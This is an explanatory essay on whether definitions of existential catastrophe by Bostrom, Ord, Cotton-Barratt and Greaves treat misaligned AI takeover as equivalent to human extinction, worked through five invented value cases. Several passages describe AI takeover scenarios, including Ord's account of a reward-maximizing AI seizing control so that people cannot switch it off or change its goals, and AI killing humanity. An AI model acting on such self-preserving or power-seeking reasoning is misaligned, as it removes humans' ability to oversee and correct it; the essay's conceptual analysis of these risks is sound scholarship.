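# Whether definitions of existential catastrophe treat AI takeover and human extinction as equivalent

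## What is being compared, and what "equivalent" could mean

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently ruins humanity's future, either by ending it early or by leaving only a small part of what it could have been worth. Human extinction is the standard example. Writers on the subject also commonly cite a takeover by misaligned artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI systems that pursue goals people did not want them to have. Both events can count as existential catastrophes yet lead to very different futures. A pandemic that kills everyone leaves nobody to build anything. After an AI takeover, someone or something is still in charge, and the future it creates could be worthless, partly good or horrible. Whether definitions of existential catastrophe treat the two as equivalent depends on the definition and on what "equivalent" means.

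### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept, first as a kind of risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later and better-known definition specifies "premature" extinction and potential for "desirable future development". Ord (2020), an Oxford philosopher, wrote more briefly in *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, that existential risks threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), took a different approach and defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

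An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance that it happens. People sometimes mix the two up. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the terms by the research group Convergence Analysis, cites a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that gave certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, that is a chance of a chance, and critics of the paper complained that they could not tell whether the number referred to pandemics that cause extinction or to pandemics that merely might.

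Cotton-Barratt and Ord use an example to explain why extinction is too narrow a concept. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and the last humans die. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. But most of the damage was done when the regime became permanent, and a useful concept should identify that as the catastrophe. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023), a survey of the possible definitions, adds other cases in which humans survive but most of the value is lost: a war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns, or climate change so extreme that it permanently and greatly reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

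Cotton-Barratt and Ord still advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction. They point out that the definitions often all agree about whether something is an existential risk, and that the simpler term is then enough. This advice is harder to apply to AI takeover, because takeover may or may not involve extinction.

The 2015 definition uses expected value, which is the average value of the ways the future could go, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. With an 80% chance of the good future and a 20% chance of extinction, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Now suppose a regime seizes power, leaving a 10% chance of a good future and a 90% chance of a future worth 0. The expected value falls to 0.1, a loss of seven-eighths, although humanity may still escape the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to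 mean whatever we care about and want in the world.

### AI takeover, human extinction and total extinction

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, from two other ways AI could leave people with less power. A group of humans might use AI to seize power over everyone else. Or the spread of AI might make the world too complicated for people to understand or steer, without any AI system seizing power.

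Even within takeover, "losing power" can mean several things. Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do, from incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build a decent life for themselves, or even to find food and shelter. A third kind is disenfranchisement, where humanity no longer has a say in the decisions that shape civilization. Disenfranchisement matters most for long-run questions, and people could be fed, housed and content under it.

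Bales treats disenfranchisement and extinction as different things that make each other more likely. People who care whether humanity continues now make many important decisions. If systems that don't care made those decisions instead, a safeguard against extinction would be lost. Extinction, in turn, leads almost automatically to disenfranchisement, since people who no longer exist are unlikely to influence anything. Bales mostly sets aside how bad disempowerment would be and allows that some cases might even be desirable, noting that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it. Neither takeover, which concerns who is in control, nor extinction, which concerns who is alive, determines by itself how much good or bad the future will contain.

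Predictions differ on whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a large fraction of people to die but thinks literal human extinction is unlikely. John Clark Levin replied that he expects a sharper split, with either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. Both call the subject highly speculative. Greenblatt also thinks that, on typical worldviews, it makes little difference to what people should do whether the chance of extinction given a takeover is 10% or 90%. This is a claim about practical equivalence, and it depends on how much value one expects surviving humans to have in a world they don't control.

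The word "extinction" needs splitting as well. Human extinction means that no humans or human descendants remain, whatever else exists. Descendants include species that evolve from us and, on the usual understanding, digital copies of human minds. Total extinction means that no Earth-originating intelligent life remains, AI included. A pandemic that kills everyone and leaves no successor brings both. An AI that kills everyone and carries on brings human extinction without total extinction, and an AI that takes control but keeps humans alive brings neither. In fact no takeover amounts to total extinction for as long as the AI lasts, because the AI is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. (It might destroy itself later, of course.)

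Greaves explains why this distinction could matter morally. She suggests that losing humanity would be worse than losing other species because humans combine a high capacity for well-being with the intelligence to raise living standards, grow in number and perhaps settle other parts of the universe. If some other kind of being had both qualities and took our place, that "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", which gives no extra weight to humans for being human. She adds in a footnote that even an AI that feels nothing and replaces humanity entirely need not bring about an existential catastrophe, if it goes on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives go well.

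For the same reason, when Greaves looks for the best definition based on extinction alone, she requires the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent *and* sentient (able to have experiences). If the only intelligence left were a non-sentient AI that created no sentient beings, Greaves's condition would be met, but total extinction would not have occurred, since something intelligent would remain.

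### Five test cases

Five invented cases, each with an assumed value, make the definitions easier to compare. For a takeover, this is the residual value, meaning the value left afterwards, on a scale where extinction without a successor is 0 and a good future is 1. A value below 0 means the outcome is worse than extinction. Case 1 is extinction with no takeover and no successor, so its value is 0.

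| Case | What happens | AI takeover? | Human extinction? | Total extinction? | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pandemic kills everyone and nothing succeeds us | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | AI kills everyone and builds a civilization without value | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| 3 | AI takes control and leaves humans a small protected share | Yes | No | No | 0.05 |
| 4 | AI kills everyone, but its civilization holds much of value | Yes | Yes | No | 0.4 |
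| 5 | AI takes control and creates vast suffering | Yes | Possibly | No | −0.5 |

These values are invented to test definitions, so the 0.4 in Case 4 is not evidence of what an AI civilization would be worth. People disagree, often by a lot, about which case a real takeover would resemble. In the table, the extinction columns are a poor guide to the value column. Humans survive in Case 3 and die out in Case 4, yet Case 4 has eight times the assumed value. Cases 1 and 2 have the same value, although only one is total extinction.

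The scale measures the long future and leaves out the suffering of the people who die at the start. A real pandemic that killed eight billion people would be worse than the immediate, painless extinction that Greaves uses as her benchmark. But she argues that most of the loss in an existential catastrophe is spread over the whole future that would have followed, so the difference at the start is small for her purposes and in these cases.

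The more contentious assumption is that extinction is much worse than a good future. This follows naturally if one judges a future by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is less clear on "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome's value depends, roughly, on how it affects particular people, because people who never exist lose nothing. Early extinction is also less likely to count as bad on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering, and some writers hold that humanity harms other animals so much that its early end would be an improvement. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and the cases rely on the same assumption. She says that anyone who rejects it will need some other benchmark.

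### Three senses of "equivalent"

Someone who calls AI takeover and human extinction equivalent may mean any of three things. The weakest claim, about *class*, is that both events meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. A stronger claim, about *loss*, is that both destroy the same amount of value. The claim that matters to a funder or a government, about *priority*, is that preventing one deserves as much money and effort as preventing the other.

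Two events can both be existential catastrophes and still destroy different amounts of value. Suppose for simplicity that the future would have been good, with a value of 1, without the events in Cases 1 and 4. The pandemic in Case 1 destroys all of that value, while the takeover in Case 4 destroys 0.6 and leaves 0.4. Both are existential catastrophes under a definition that includes any event destroying more than half of the future's value. Turning a certain Case 1 into a certain Case 4 would save 0.4, two-fifths of everything at stake, but the number of existential catastrophes would not change, so a person who only counted catastrophes would see no reason to do it.

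The class has no upper limit on loss either. It includes case 5, with a loss of 1.5, which is 50% more than the loss from the pandemic. So a takeover can be much less bad than extinction, or much worse, and still share its name.

Two outcomes can be equally bad without deserving equal priority. Bostrom noted in 2002 that the seriousness of a risk depends partly on how likely the bad outcome is and how far people can change that likelihood. Cases 1 and 2 are each a loss of 1, but if a given budget would cut the probability of the pandemic by 0.1 percentage points and that of the takeover by only 0.01, spending it on the pandemic would prevent ten times as much expected loss. This difference depends on vaccines, laboratories, the state of AI research and how much other people are already spending, not on the value of the two outcomes.

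This can also reverse an ordering based on loss. Suppose the same budget could cut the chance of the pandemic in Case 1 by 0.1 percentage points or the chance of the takeover in Case 4 by 0.2. Spending it on the pandemic gains 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 in expected value. Spending it on the takeover gains 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, which is slightly more, even though the takeover is less bad. The two are equally worth working to prevent when the budget buys about 1.67 times as large a cut in the probability of Case 4 as in that of Case 1, even though their losses still differ by 0.4.

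## Bostrom's definition and the place of AI takeover in it

Bostrom's 2002 definition can be met in two ways: annihilation, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. An AI takeover might meet either. The difference matters because, on his later account, people can check whether extinction has occurred without deciding what is valuable, but they can't judge whether most takeovers are existential catastrophes without deciding that.

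### One scenario in two classes

Bostrom reached the definition by sorting risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Existential risks are global in scope and "terminal" in intensity. A terminal outcome either kills its victims or cripples them for good, so that they can never live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain damage and a lifetime prison sentence. From the start, therefore, the category included outcomes that people survive as well as death.

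He then divided existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings highly enhanced by technology. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises, but only within an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization slowly evolves until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

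Bostrom lists bangs roughly in order of probability and puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In this scenario, people build a machine vastly more intelligent than themselves and mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. For example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom also lists "flawed superintelligence" among the shrieks. His one-sentence description, which begins with "Again", says that a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals people gave it. The two entries are hard to tell apart, because the machine that builds the calculator has also taken over and is also pursuing a faulty goal.

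By Bostrom's own definitions, the calculator shouldn't be a bang, because a bang requires the end of Earth-originating intelligent life and the calculator is itself a superintelligence from Earth. It would fit better among the shrieks if an AI can count as a form of posthumanity, as a footnote suggests. There Bostrom writes that if a superintelligence decided to hold humanity back indefinitely, the result would be a shriek unless the machine were too limited to count as some form of posthumanity itself. (The footnote belongs to the list of crunches but has the word "whimper", apparently by mistake.) On that reasoning, most takeovers by a superintelligence are shrieks, whether or not any humans survive, and listing the calculator under bangs makes sense only if a bang means the end of the human species.

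Machines also appear among Bostrom's whimpers. In an appendix, he describes a future in which machine intelligences and digital copies of human minds reproduce almost instantly and compete for resources. Those that spend resources on unproductive activities like play lose ground, and the winning activities may not even involve consciousness. This need not be a takeover, since it can happen without any AI system seizing power.

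### The 2013 definition and its four classes

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) gives the definition that most later writers cite. An existential risk is one that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes an extinction that comes after humanity has achieved a reasonably large part of what it could. Bostrom calls it an existential success if civilization flourishes until the universe runs out of usable energy.

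He also replaced the four classes with new ones based on "technological maturity", which means having economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. Human extinction now means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilization collapses for good, levels off or goes through endless cycles of collapse and recovery. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the value that could otherwise have been realized is achievable, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this later. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but something later ruins them permanently.

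Most of the takeovers people worry about would count as flawed realization. Stagnation is unlikely because an AI that could take over the world and keep it would probably be very capable, and Bostrom says in a footnote that a machine civilization that could rapidly invent the relevant technologies would already count as mature. Subsequent ruination would apply only if the takeover came after civilization had reached maturity with good prospects. He thinks the likelier threats at that stage are hostile extraterrestrials or the operators of a simulation we might be living in.

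In Bostrom's first example of a flawed realization, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but people have built the machines in a way that leaves them without consciousness. The resulting civilization might be rich and powerful, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He adds less extreme versions, such as a future with far less consciousness than its resources allow, or one with a vast number of minds that are much less happy than they could have been. He doesn't specify whether the machines replaced us peacefully or killed us. There may be no humans left in either case, but he classifies the example as flawed realization rather than extinction.

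### Whose extinction?

This is possible because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and a footnote defines "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He chose this broad meaning because he sees no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If people modified themselves so heavily that they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, the change might be very desirable, and permanently ruling out all such changes could itself be an existential catastrophe. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the same idea to AI. It says that a decision to "merge or replace ourselves with intelligent machines" would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, although it might be one if the new beings had far worse lives than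 humans have.

These examples involve changes that people choose, or at least drift into, but the definition doesn't require consent. An AI that can run a civilization has language, science and technology, and it comes from Earth. Taken literally, then, the definition implies that "humanity" would survive even if such an AI killed every human being. Bostrom offers the unconscious machines as a case where *humanity* develops mature technology and fails to put it to good use. If those machines can count as a continuation of humanity, it is difficult to exclude a hostile AI on the grounds that a machine isn't "life".

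Elsewhere Bostrom slips back to the ordinary meaning of "humanity". In discussing extinction, he imagines a new intelligent species evolving on Earth to fill the niche left by "an extinct humanity". He observes that this would be less likely if the catastrophe that ended "the human species" had also killed the great apes, and warns that the new species might lack qualities we have reason to value. But any such species would be Earth-originating intelligent life, and so part of "humanity" in his official sense. The passage reads more naturally if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*.

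The passage is consistent if we read it charitably as allowing Earth-originating intelligent life to go extinct and arise again millions of years later. But this reading doesn't help to classify an AI takeover as extinction, because the AI exists before the last human dies, so intelligent life never disappears from the Earth.

The choice of meaning also affects how to read Bostrom's remark that every scenario involving humanity's premature extinction will count as an existential catastrophe, even though some may be "relatively benign" according to some theories of value. If "humanity" means the human species, the benign scenarios presumably include those where a worthy successor replaces us, and replacement by an AI civilization full of good lives would still be an existential catastrophe. If it means all Earth-originating intelligent life, there is no successor at that point, and extinction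 is benign only to someone who thinks an empty world is no great loss. Bostrom cites one philosopher who holds such a view, James Lenman, who argues that it largely doesn't matter when humankind goes extinct, as long as it isn't too soon.

### Two kinds of test

Bostrom says explicitly that his classes of extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, which depend on whether anyone is left and what technology they reached. Flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative, so classifying a future under either requires a judgement about what is valuable. He compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. Nobody needs a political philosophy to see that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, but people can't classify some other cases without taking a stand on values.

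Bostrom's earlier treatment of extinction included a small value judgement. In 2002 he wrote that the definition of bangs implicitly assumes it is not worse to be alive, and that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's choosing to stop reproducing should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he had removed this assumption, stating that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, though he expected most to be.

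Under Bostrom's definition, therefore, people's values can affect whether they count an AI takeover as an existential catastrophe, but not whether they count a pandemic that kills everyone as one. Someone who believes the world would be better without intelligent life has to agree that such a pandemic is an existential catastrophe, even if they would welcome it. Someone who believes an AI civilization would be just as good as ours can deny that a takeover is an existential catastrophe at all. In discussing whether a definition should be descriptive, Greaves points out that people who disagree about values will disagree either about which events are existential catastrophes or about how bad such catastrophes are, and she finds neither arrangement clearly better for discussion. Bostrom's definition leads to the first kind of disagreement about takeover and the second about extinction.

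Someone who calls a pandemic an existential catastrophe is therefore saying that it ended intelligent life early, whereas someone who calls a takeover one, under the broad meaning of humanity, has already judged that little value remains. That classification is therefore not evidence that takeovers leave little value.

Existential *risk* is a wider category than existential catastrophe because we are uncertain about values. Bostrom argues that if we don't know whether an outcome would be terrible, we can treat it as a risk in the sense that matters for decisions, just as an empty cave is risky to someone who can't tell whether a lion lives there. This applies even when we know exactly what will happen and are unsure only how good it would be. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, we might choose a future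 that looked like the best one possible but was dismally flawed. An AI takeover could therefore be an existential risk for anyone who reasonably suspects that the AI's civilization would be worthless, even if it turned out not to be an existential catastrophe.

### The five cases

In the test cases, the pandemic strikes before technological maturity, every AI civilization reaches maturity, and nobody can undo the outcome. Their classification then depends on which meaning of "humanity" one uses.

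| Case | Residual value | Humanity = Earth-originating intelligent life | Humanity = the human species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pandemic, no successor | 0 | Extinction | Extinction |
| 2. AI kills everyone, civilization without value | 0 | Flawed realization | Extinction |
| 3. AI in control, humans keep a small share | 0.05 | Flawed realization | Flawed realization |
| 4. AI kills everyone, much of value remains | 0.4 | Open, probably not an existential catastrophe | Extinction |
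| 5. AI creates vast suffering | −0.5 | Flawed realization | Flawed realization, or extinction if no humans survive |

Cases 1, 2, 3 and 5 are existential catastrophes on either meaning, although the reason can differ. On the official meaning, Case 2 belongs under flawed realization because it closely resembles the unconscious machines. Under Greaves's test, which counts only sentient intelligent life, it could count as extinction.

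In Case 3, the surviving humans might be perfectly content, but the future would still be a flawed realization because only 5% of the value of a good future is left. Conversely, an AI that ran a magnificent civilization against our wishes would not cause an existential catastrophe simply by ruling, since loss of control is not one of the criteria. If the humans have a slight chance of regaining control, it is unclear whether the loss is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise this difficulty with the example of a totalitarian regime.

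In Case 4, the verdict depends on which meaning of "humanity" is used. If humanity is the human species, killing every human is premature extinction, even though 0.4 of the possible value is still realized. On the broader meaning, the question is whether 0.4 is "a small part" of the value that could have been realized. Bostrom gives no number. He writes of a small part or a small fraction for a flawed realization, and requires "a reasonably large part" of humanity's potential for a successful ending. Two-fifths isn't obviously either. In 2002 he used the stronger phrase "tiny part" for what a shriek might realize of what was possible and desirable, and two-fifths is certainly more than that. On the ordinary meaning of the words, Case 4 is probably not a flawed realization.

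Whether Case 4 counts as a flawed realization might depend on the standard of comparison. The scale for the five cases gives 1 to a good future, but Bostrom's standard is what mature technology could achieve, and he describes the goal as putting most of the attainable resources in the universe to near-optimal use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that his definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach. Suppose this best achievable future were worth 10. Case 4 would then realize a dismal 4% of the achievable value, but the "good" future would realize only 10%, and might well count as a flawed realization too, even with humans in charge and nobody harmed. A standard strict enough to include Case 4 would also include many futures that most people would be delighted with.

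If Case 4 does fall outside the definition, an AI could murder eight billion people without causing an existential catastrophe. Many readers will think a definition with this consequence is wrong. In its defence, the term is meant to identify damage to the whole long future, and an event can be a monstrous crime without doing that kind of damage. The species meaning also has odd results. In a variant of Case 4, the AI could let humans live and the total value could again be 0.4. Under the species meaning, the version with the killings is an existential catastrophe and the version without them probably isn't, although the long-run value is the same in both.

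Bostrom does give a reason to worry in advance about something like Case 4. He argues that our understanding of value may be confused, so it is worth preserving our ability to recognize value and steer the future accordingly. He wants humanity to reach great power with its values uncorrupted. A takeover by an AI with alien values hardly fits that aim, even if its civilization turns out fairly well. But this is advice about what to aim for under uncertainty, and it does not change the criterion for a flawed realization, which concerns how much value the future can hold.

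The phrase "a small part of the value" fits Case 5 awkwardly, because negative value isn't a part of anything, but it would be perverse to exclude the case for that reason. In 2002 Bostrom discussed a single digitized human mind that becomes superintelligent and shapes the world to its own egoistic preferences. He classed this scenario as a shriek, even though he noted that in the worst case the resulting world would be "worse than worthless". In a footnote to the 2013 paper, he mentions that one could add a level of "hellish severity" for conditions much worse than death, but he sets the possibility aside. So Case 5 is an existential catastrophe, but the classification has no separate category for outcomes worse than extinction.

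### "Comparable seriousness"

Bostrom calls the three classes other than extinction "of comparable seriousness" because they could involve "similarly enormous losses of expected value". This is the closest he comes to claiming that takeover and extinction are equally bad, and he supports it with two arguments.

The grid Bostrom uses to sort risks, revised from his 2002 version, gives only weak support for treating extinction and the other classes of existential risk as equal. Every existential risk has a scope that covers all or almost all future generations and a severity that is at least "crushing", which he defines as "causing death or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life". Extinction and the other classes therefore share a box, but a box covers a range. The grid shows only that all the outcomes in the box are worse than those in the milder categories.

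The other argument is about how many people could live in the future. Bostrom estimates that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future people, assuming a population of one billion for a billion years. If civilization spreads through space and most minds run on computers, his lower estimate is equivalent to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If humanity instead stagnates and lives happily on Earth for the full billion years, it achieves one part in 10³⁶ of the larger figure. Measured by the number of good lives, such a future is almost as great a loss as extinction, even if nobody in it feels that anything has gone wrong. Bostrom argues similarly about flawed realization. A persistent inefficiency adds up to an enormous loss over an astronomically long future, and he gives this as the reason a future can be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

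This is good support for the claim that the losses are of a similar order, but it doesn't establish that they are equal, and with numbers this large the difference is important. If an event destroys 60% of 10⁵² lives, the loss is 6 × 10⁵¹, which is comparable to losing all of them. But the 4 × 10⁵¹ lives that remain are 4 × 10³⁵ times as many as Bostrom estimates could ever live on Earth. He also suggests that it might be well worth accepting a temporary fall in welfare to make the long-run use of resources slightly more efficient. Someone who accepts that can hardly treat a difference of two-fifths of the future as negligible.

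For flawed realizations with some positive value, the claim that the loss is "comparable" to that from extinction is close to being true by definition. An outcome counts as a flawed realization only if it realizes a small part of the achievable value, so most of that value must be lost. If small means less than a tenth, the loss is more than nine-tenths of what extinction would destroy. The claim therefore provides little information about takeovers in general, since it applies only to those that leave almost nothing of value. Whether most real takeovers would do so is a separate question, and some writers hold that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. When an outcome has negative value, as in Case 5, the loss is greater than that from extinction.

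Bostrom writes only that the losses are "potentially" similar, and he compares whole classes of outcome, not every member of one class with every member of another. He also leaves probability aside here, although elsewhere in the paper it is one of three factors that determine how serious a risk is, along with scope and severity.

### When one catastrophe pre-empts another

The clearest sign that he did not mean all existential catastrophes are equally bad comes later in the same paper. Bostrom writes that it is not a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad or that reducing existential risk is right. An existential catastrophe could be beneficial, for example, if it pre-empted a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

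For example, if Case 5 were otherwise certain, the pandemic of Case 1 would raise the value of the future from −0.5 to 0. That doesn't make the pandemic good in any ordinary sense, and it would raise the expected value only if Case 5 were likely enough. Suppose that without the pandemic there is a probability *p* of Case 5 and otherwise a good future worth 1. The expected value without the pandemic is then (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5*p*, which is above zero whenever *p* is less than two-thirds. Even a 60% chance of Case 5 would leave the future with an expected value of 0.1, which the pandemic would reduce to 0.

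Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is that we should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. By this rule, replacing Case 5 with Case 1 is no improvement, because both are existential catastrophes. Bostrom offers the rule as an aid to setting priorities and says it does not always hold.

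## Ord's definition and the meaning of potential

Bostrom's definition has one clause for extinction and another for lost potential, while Ord's *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe simply as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves explains that Ord doesn't mention extinction because his definition already covers it, since humanity's potential would be lost if humanity went extinct.

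Ord's shorter wording removes an asymmetry in Bostrom's definition, under which a pandemic that kills everyone automatically counts as an existential catastrophe, but most takeovers count only if little value remains. Ord asks of both whether humanity still has its potential afterwards. In principle, every human could die without an existential catastrophe, provided the potential survived in some successor. Whether an AI could be that successor depends on what Ord means by "humanity" and "potential".

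### Who counts as humanity

Ord uses "humanity" broadly. He cares about what happens to animals, the environment and whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*, but he singles out humans because they are the only moral agents we know of, meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons and decide to do what is best. If we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" includes them too. Michael Aird, who wrote Convergence Analysis's guide to the terms, accordingly speaks of the potential of humanity or its "descendants".

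Greaves considers Bostrom's and Ord's definitions essentially equivalent, since Ord intends "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life". That is fair for most risks but not for AI takeover, because Bostrom's criterion is intelligence and Ord's is moral agency. An AI that had language, science and technology but was completely unmoved by moral argument would be part of humanity in Bostrom's official sense but not in Ord's. If it killed everyone, Ord could say that humanity had gone extinct, whereas Bostrom would have to ask how much value the AI was producing.

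The broad meaning also has critics. An article in Salon (2023) distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no successor. The article argues that people who think like Ord would be quite happy with terminal extinction if a "better" posthuman species replaced us. It cites Ord's remark that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Ord is arguing there against keeping humanity permanently in its present form, which is very different from hoping that it dies out.

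### Where AI takeover fits among Ord's three classes

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilization. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives, but in "a terrible form, with little or no value".

Unaligned AI doesn't fit into a single class in this scheme, because the classes describe outcomes and AI is a cause. In the book's passage on AI, reprinted in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), Ord focuses on who ends up in control. He writes that humanity can currently choose its own future, while chimpanzees and blackbirds can't. A sufficiently intelligent system that maximizes a reward would have reason to take that control away, since people might otherwise switch it off or change its goals.

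An AI takeover could lead to either extinction or dystopia. In one route to power that Ord describes, the AI gets people under its influence to cripple the rest of humanity with weapons of mass destruction. But he also compares failed attempts to give AI human values to *Brave New World*, a novel about a contented and shallow society, and to *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots built to protect people stop them from doing almost anything for themselves. Humans survive in both. Ord calls these "sort of best-case scenarios", because they assume the builders were at least trying to give the system human values.

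The boundary between the classes is blurred, much as it was in Bostrom's lists. One of Ord's examples of dystopia is a world where people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realizing how much less valuable the machines are. No humans would be left in that world, so it also fits his description of extinction. Case 2 has the same result, but nobody chose it.

Case 3 is more clearly a dystopia. Ord divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of those living in them want them. A takeover that leaves humans a small share looks like the middle type, which some impose on others, but only if the AI counts as one of those living in it. Case 5 is a dystopia if anyone survives. The label makes little difference for all three cases, since each counts as an existential catastrophe either way. Case 4 fits badly because it is a world without humans that doesn't have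 "little or no value", and it may not be extinction either if the AI counts as part of humanity.

### Three ways to measure potential

Ord says he deliberately did not define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential, though he considers some options in an endnote. Greaves examines three: the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, and the expected value if humanity acts as well as it can.

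In the original five cases, the outcome is certain and nobody can change it. If the AI is not part of humanity, all three measures give the same answer, because the only remaining future is also the best one remaining. Potential falls from 1 to the value assumed in each case: 0, 0, 0.05, 0.4 and −0.5. The measures give different answers when the outcome is slightly less certain or when the AI counts as part of humanity.

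If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it can fall but never rise, because a future that has become impossible presumably can't become possible again. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party and so perhaps loses the chance of a lifelong relationship with a soulmate they would have met there.

Greaves objects that nothing may ever become strictly impossible. The two people might meet some other way. Even after extinction, an extremely improbable quantum fluctuation could randomly rearrange matter and restore humanity down to the last atom. Potential would then stay at 1 in all five cases, including the pandemic. One could reply that only realistic possibilities count, but "realistic" has to mean something like "likely enough", and once probabilities matter, she thinks expected value is the natural measure.

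She also objects that this measure misses obvious catastrophes. In her example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has technology that makes it very likely to last until humans die out. People still have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is still available, so potential in this sense has hardly changed, yet the takeover is surely an existential catastrophe despite that 1% chance.

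The problem is even worse for AI, because a takeover, unlike the pandemic, leaves behind an agent that could create a magnificent future but doesn't want to. If there is any realistic chance that its goals will change, the best future remains possible. The pandemic would then be an existential catastrophe (leaving quantum miracles aside), but the takeovers in Cases 2 to 5 would not be, including the one that creates vast suffering. This measure does separate takeover from extinction, but it's hard to see why anyone would want to draw the distinction this way.

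Ord can't have literally meant that potential is the best future still possible. Aird quotes him as including cases "where there remains some remote chance of recovery" among those where the destruction of potential is nearly complete. Under that definition, a remote chance of full recovery would leave potential intact.

Expected value handles these cases better. If the good future is worth 1 and the regime's future is worth 0, Greaves's dictatorship cuts expected value from 1 to 0.01. If each of the four takeovers has a 1% chance of turning out well after all, expected value is about 0.01 in Case 2, 0.06 in Case 3, 0.41 in Case 4 and −0.49 in Case 5, so that chance barely affects the results. Potential can also recover. If people overthrow the regime, Greaves suggests describing the result as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that causes an equally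 large gain. She concludes that a definition based on potential, properly understood, is equivalent to one based on expected value.

The word "potential" still doesn't quite fit a definition based on expected value. A gifted student who will probably drop out has a lot of potential but poor prospects, and expected value measures prospects. Aird distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a scenario where humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well.

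One could respect this distinction by measuring the expected value of the future assuming that humanity acts as well as it can. This choice affects how bad a takeover looks. Suppose that without a takeover, humanity had a 50% chance of wasting its opportunities and ending up with a future worth 0, and a 50% chance of a future worth 1. The plain expected value was then 0.5, and Case 4, which leaves 0.4, destroys a fifth of it. If the expected value would have been 1 had humanity acted as well as it could, then by that measure the same takeover destroys three-fifths.

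Greaves thinks this measure is a mistake. Many scenarios worry us because we don't expect humanity to follow the best policy. Human dictators could step down, and would if everyone acted as well as possible, so a measure that assumes ideal behaviour doesn't count their dictatorship as a loss of potential. Some of Ord's examples have the same problem. He lists worlds that forever fail to recognize some important harm or injustice, but people at their best would presumably recognize it.

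Her objection is weaker for AI takeover if the AI isn't part of humanity. In Case 3, the AI would stay in charge however well the surviving humans behaved, so potential still falls to about 0.05. If the AI does count as part of humanity, the objection is much stronger. The AI in Case 5 could stop creating suffering and build a good future, and "humanity acting as well as it can" would include the AI doing this. Potential would therefore still be 1 while the AI went on creating vast suffering. It would also be 1 in Cases 2, 3 and 4, and only the pandemic would reduce it.

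### Is the loss one of control or of value?

Expected value is therefore the best of the three measures, but it doesn't determine whose value to count. In Case 4, an AI kills everyone and builds a civilization worth 0.4, which leaves open whether that 0.4 is part of *humanity's* potential.

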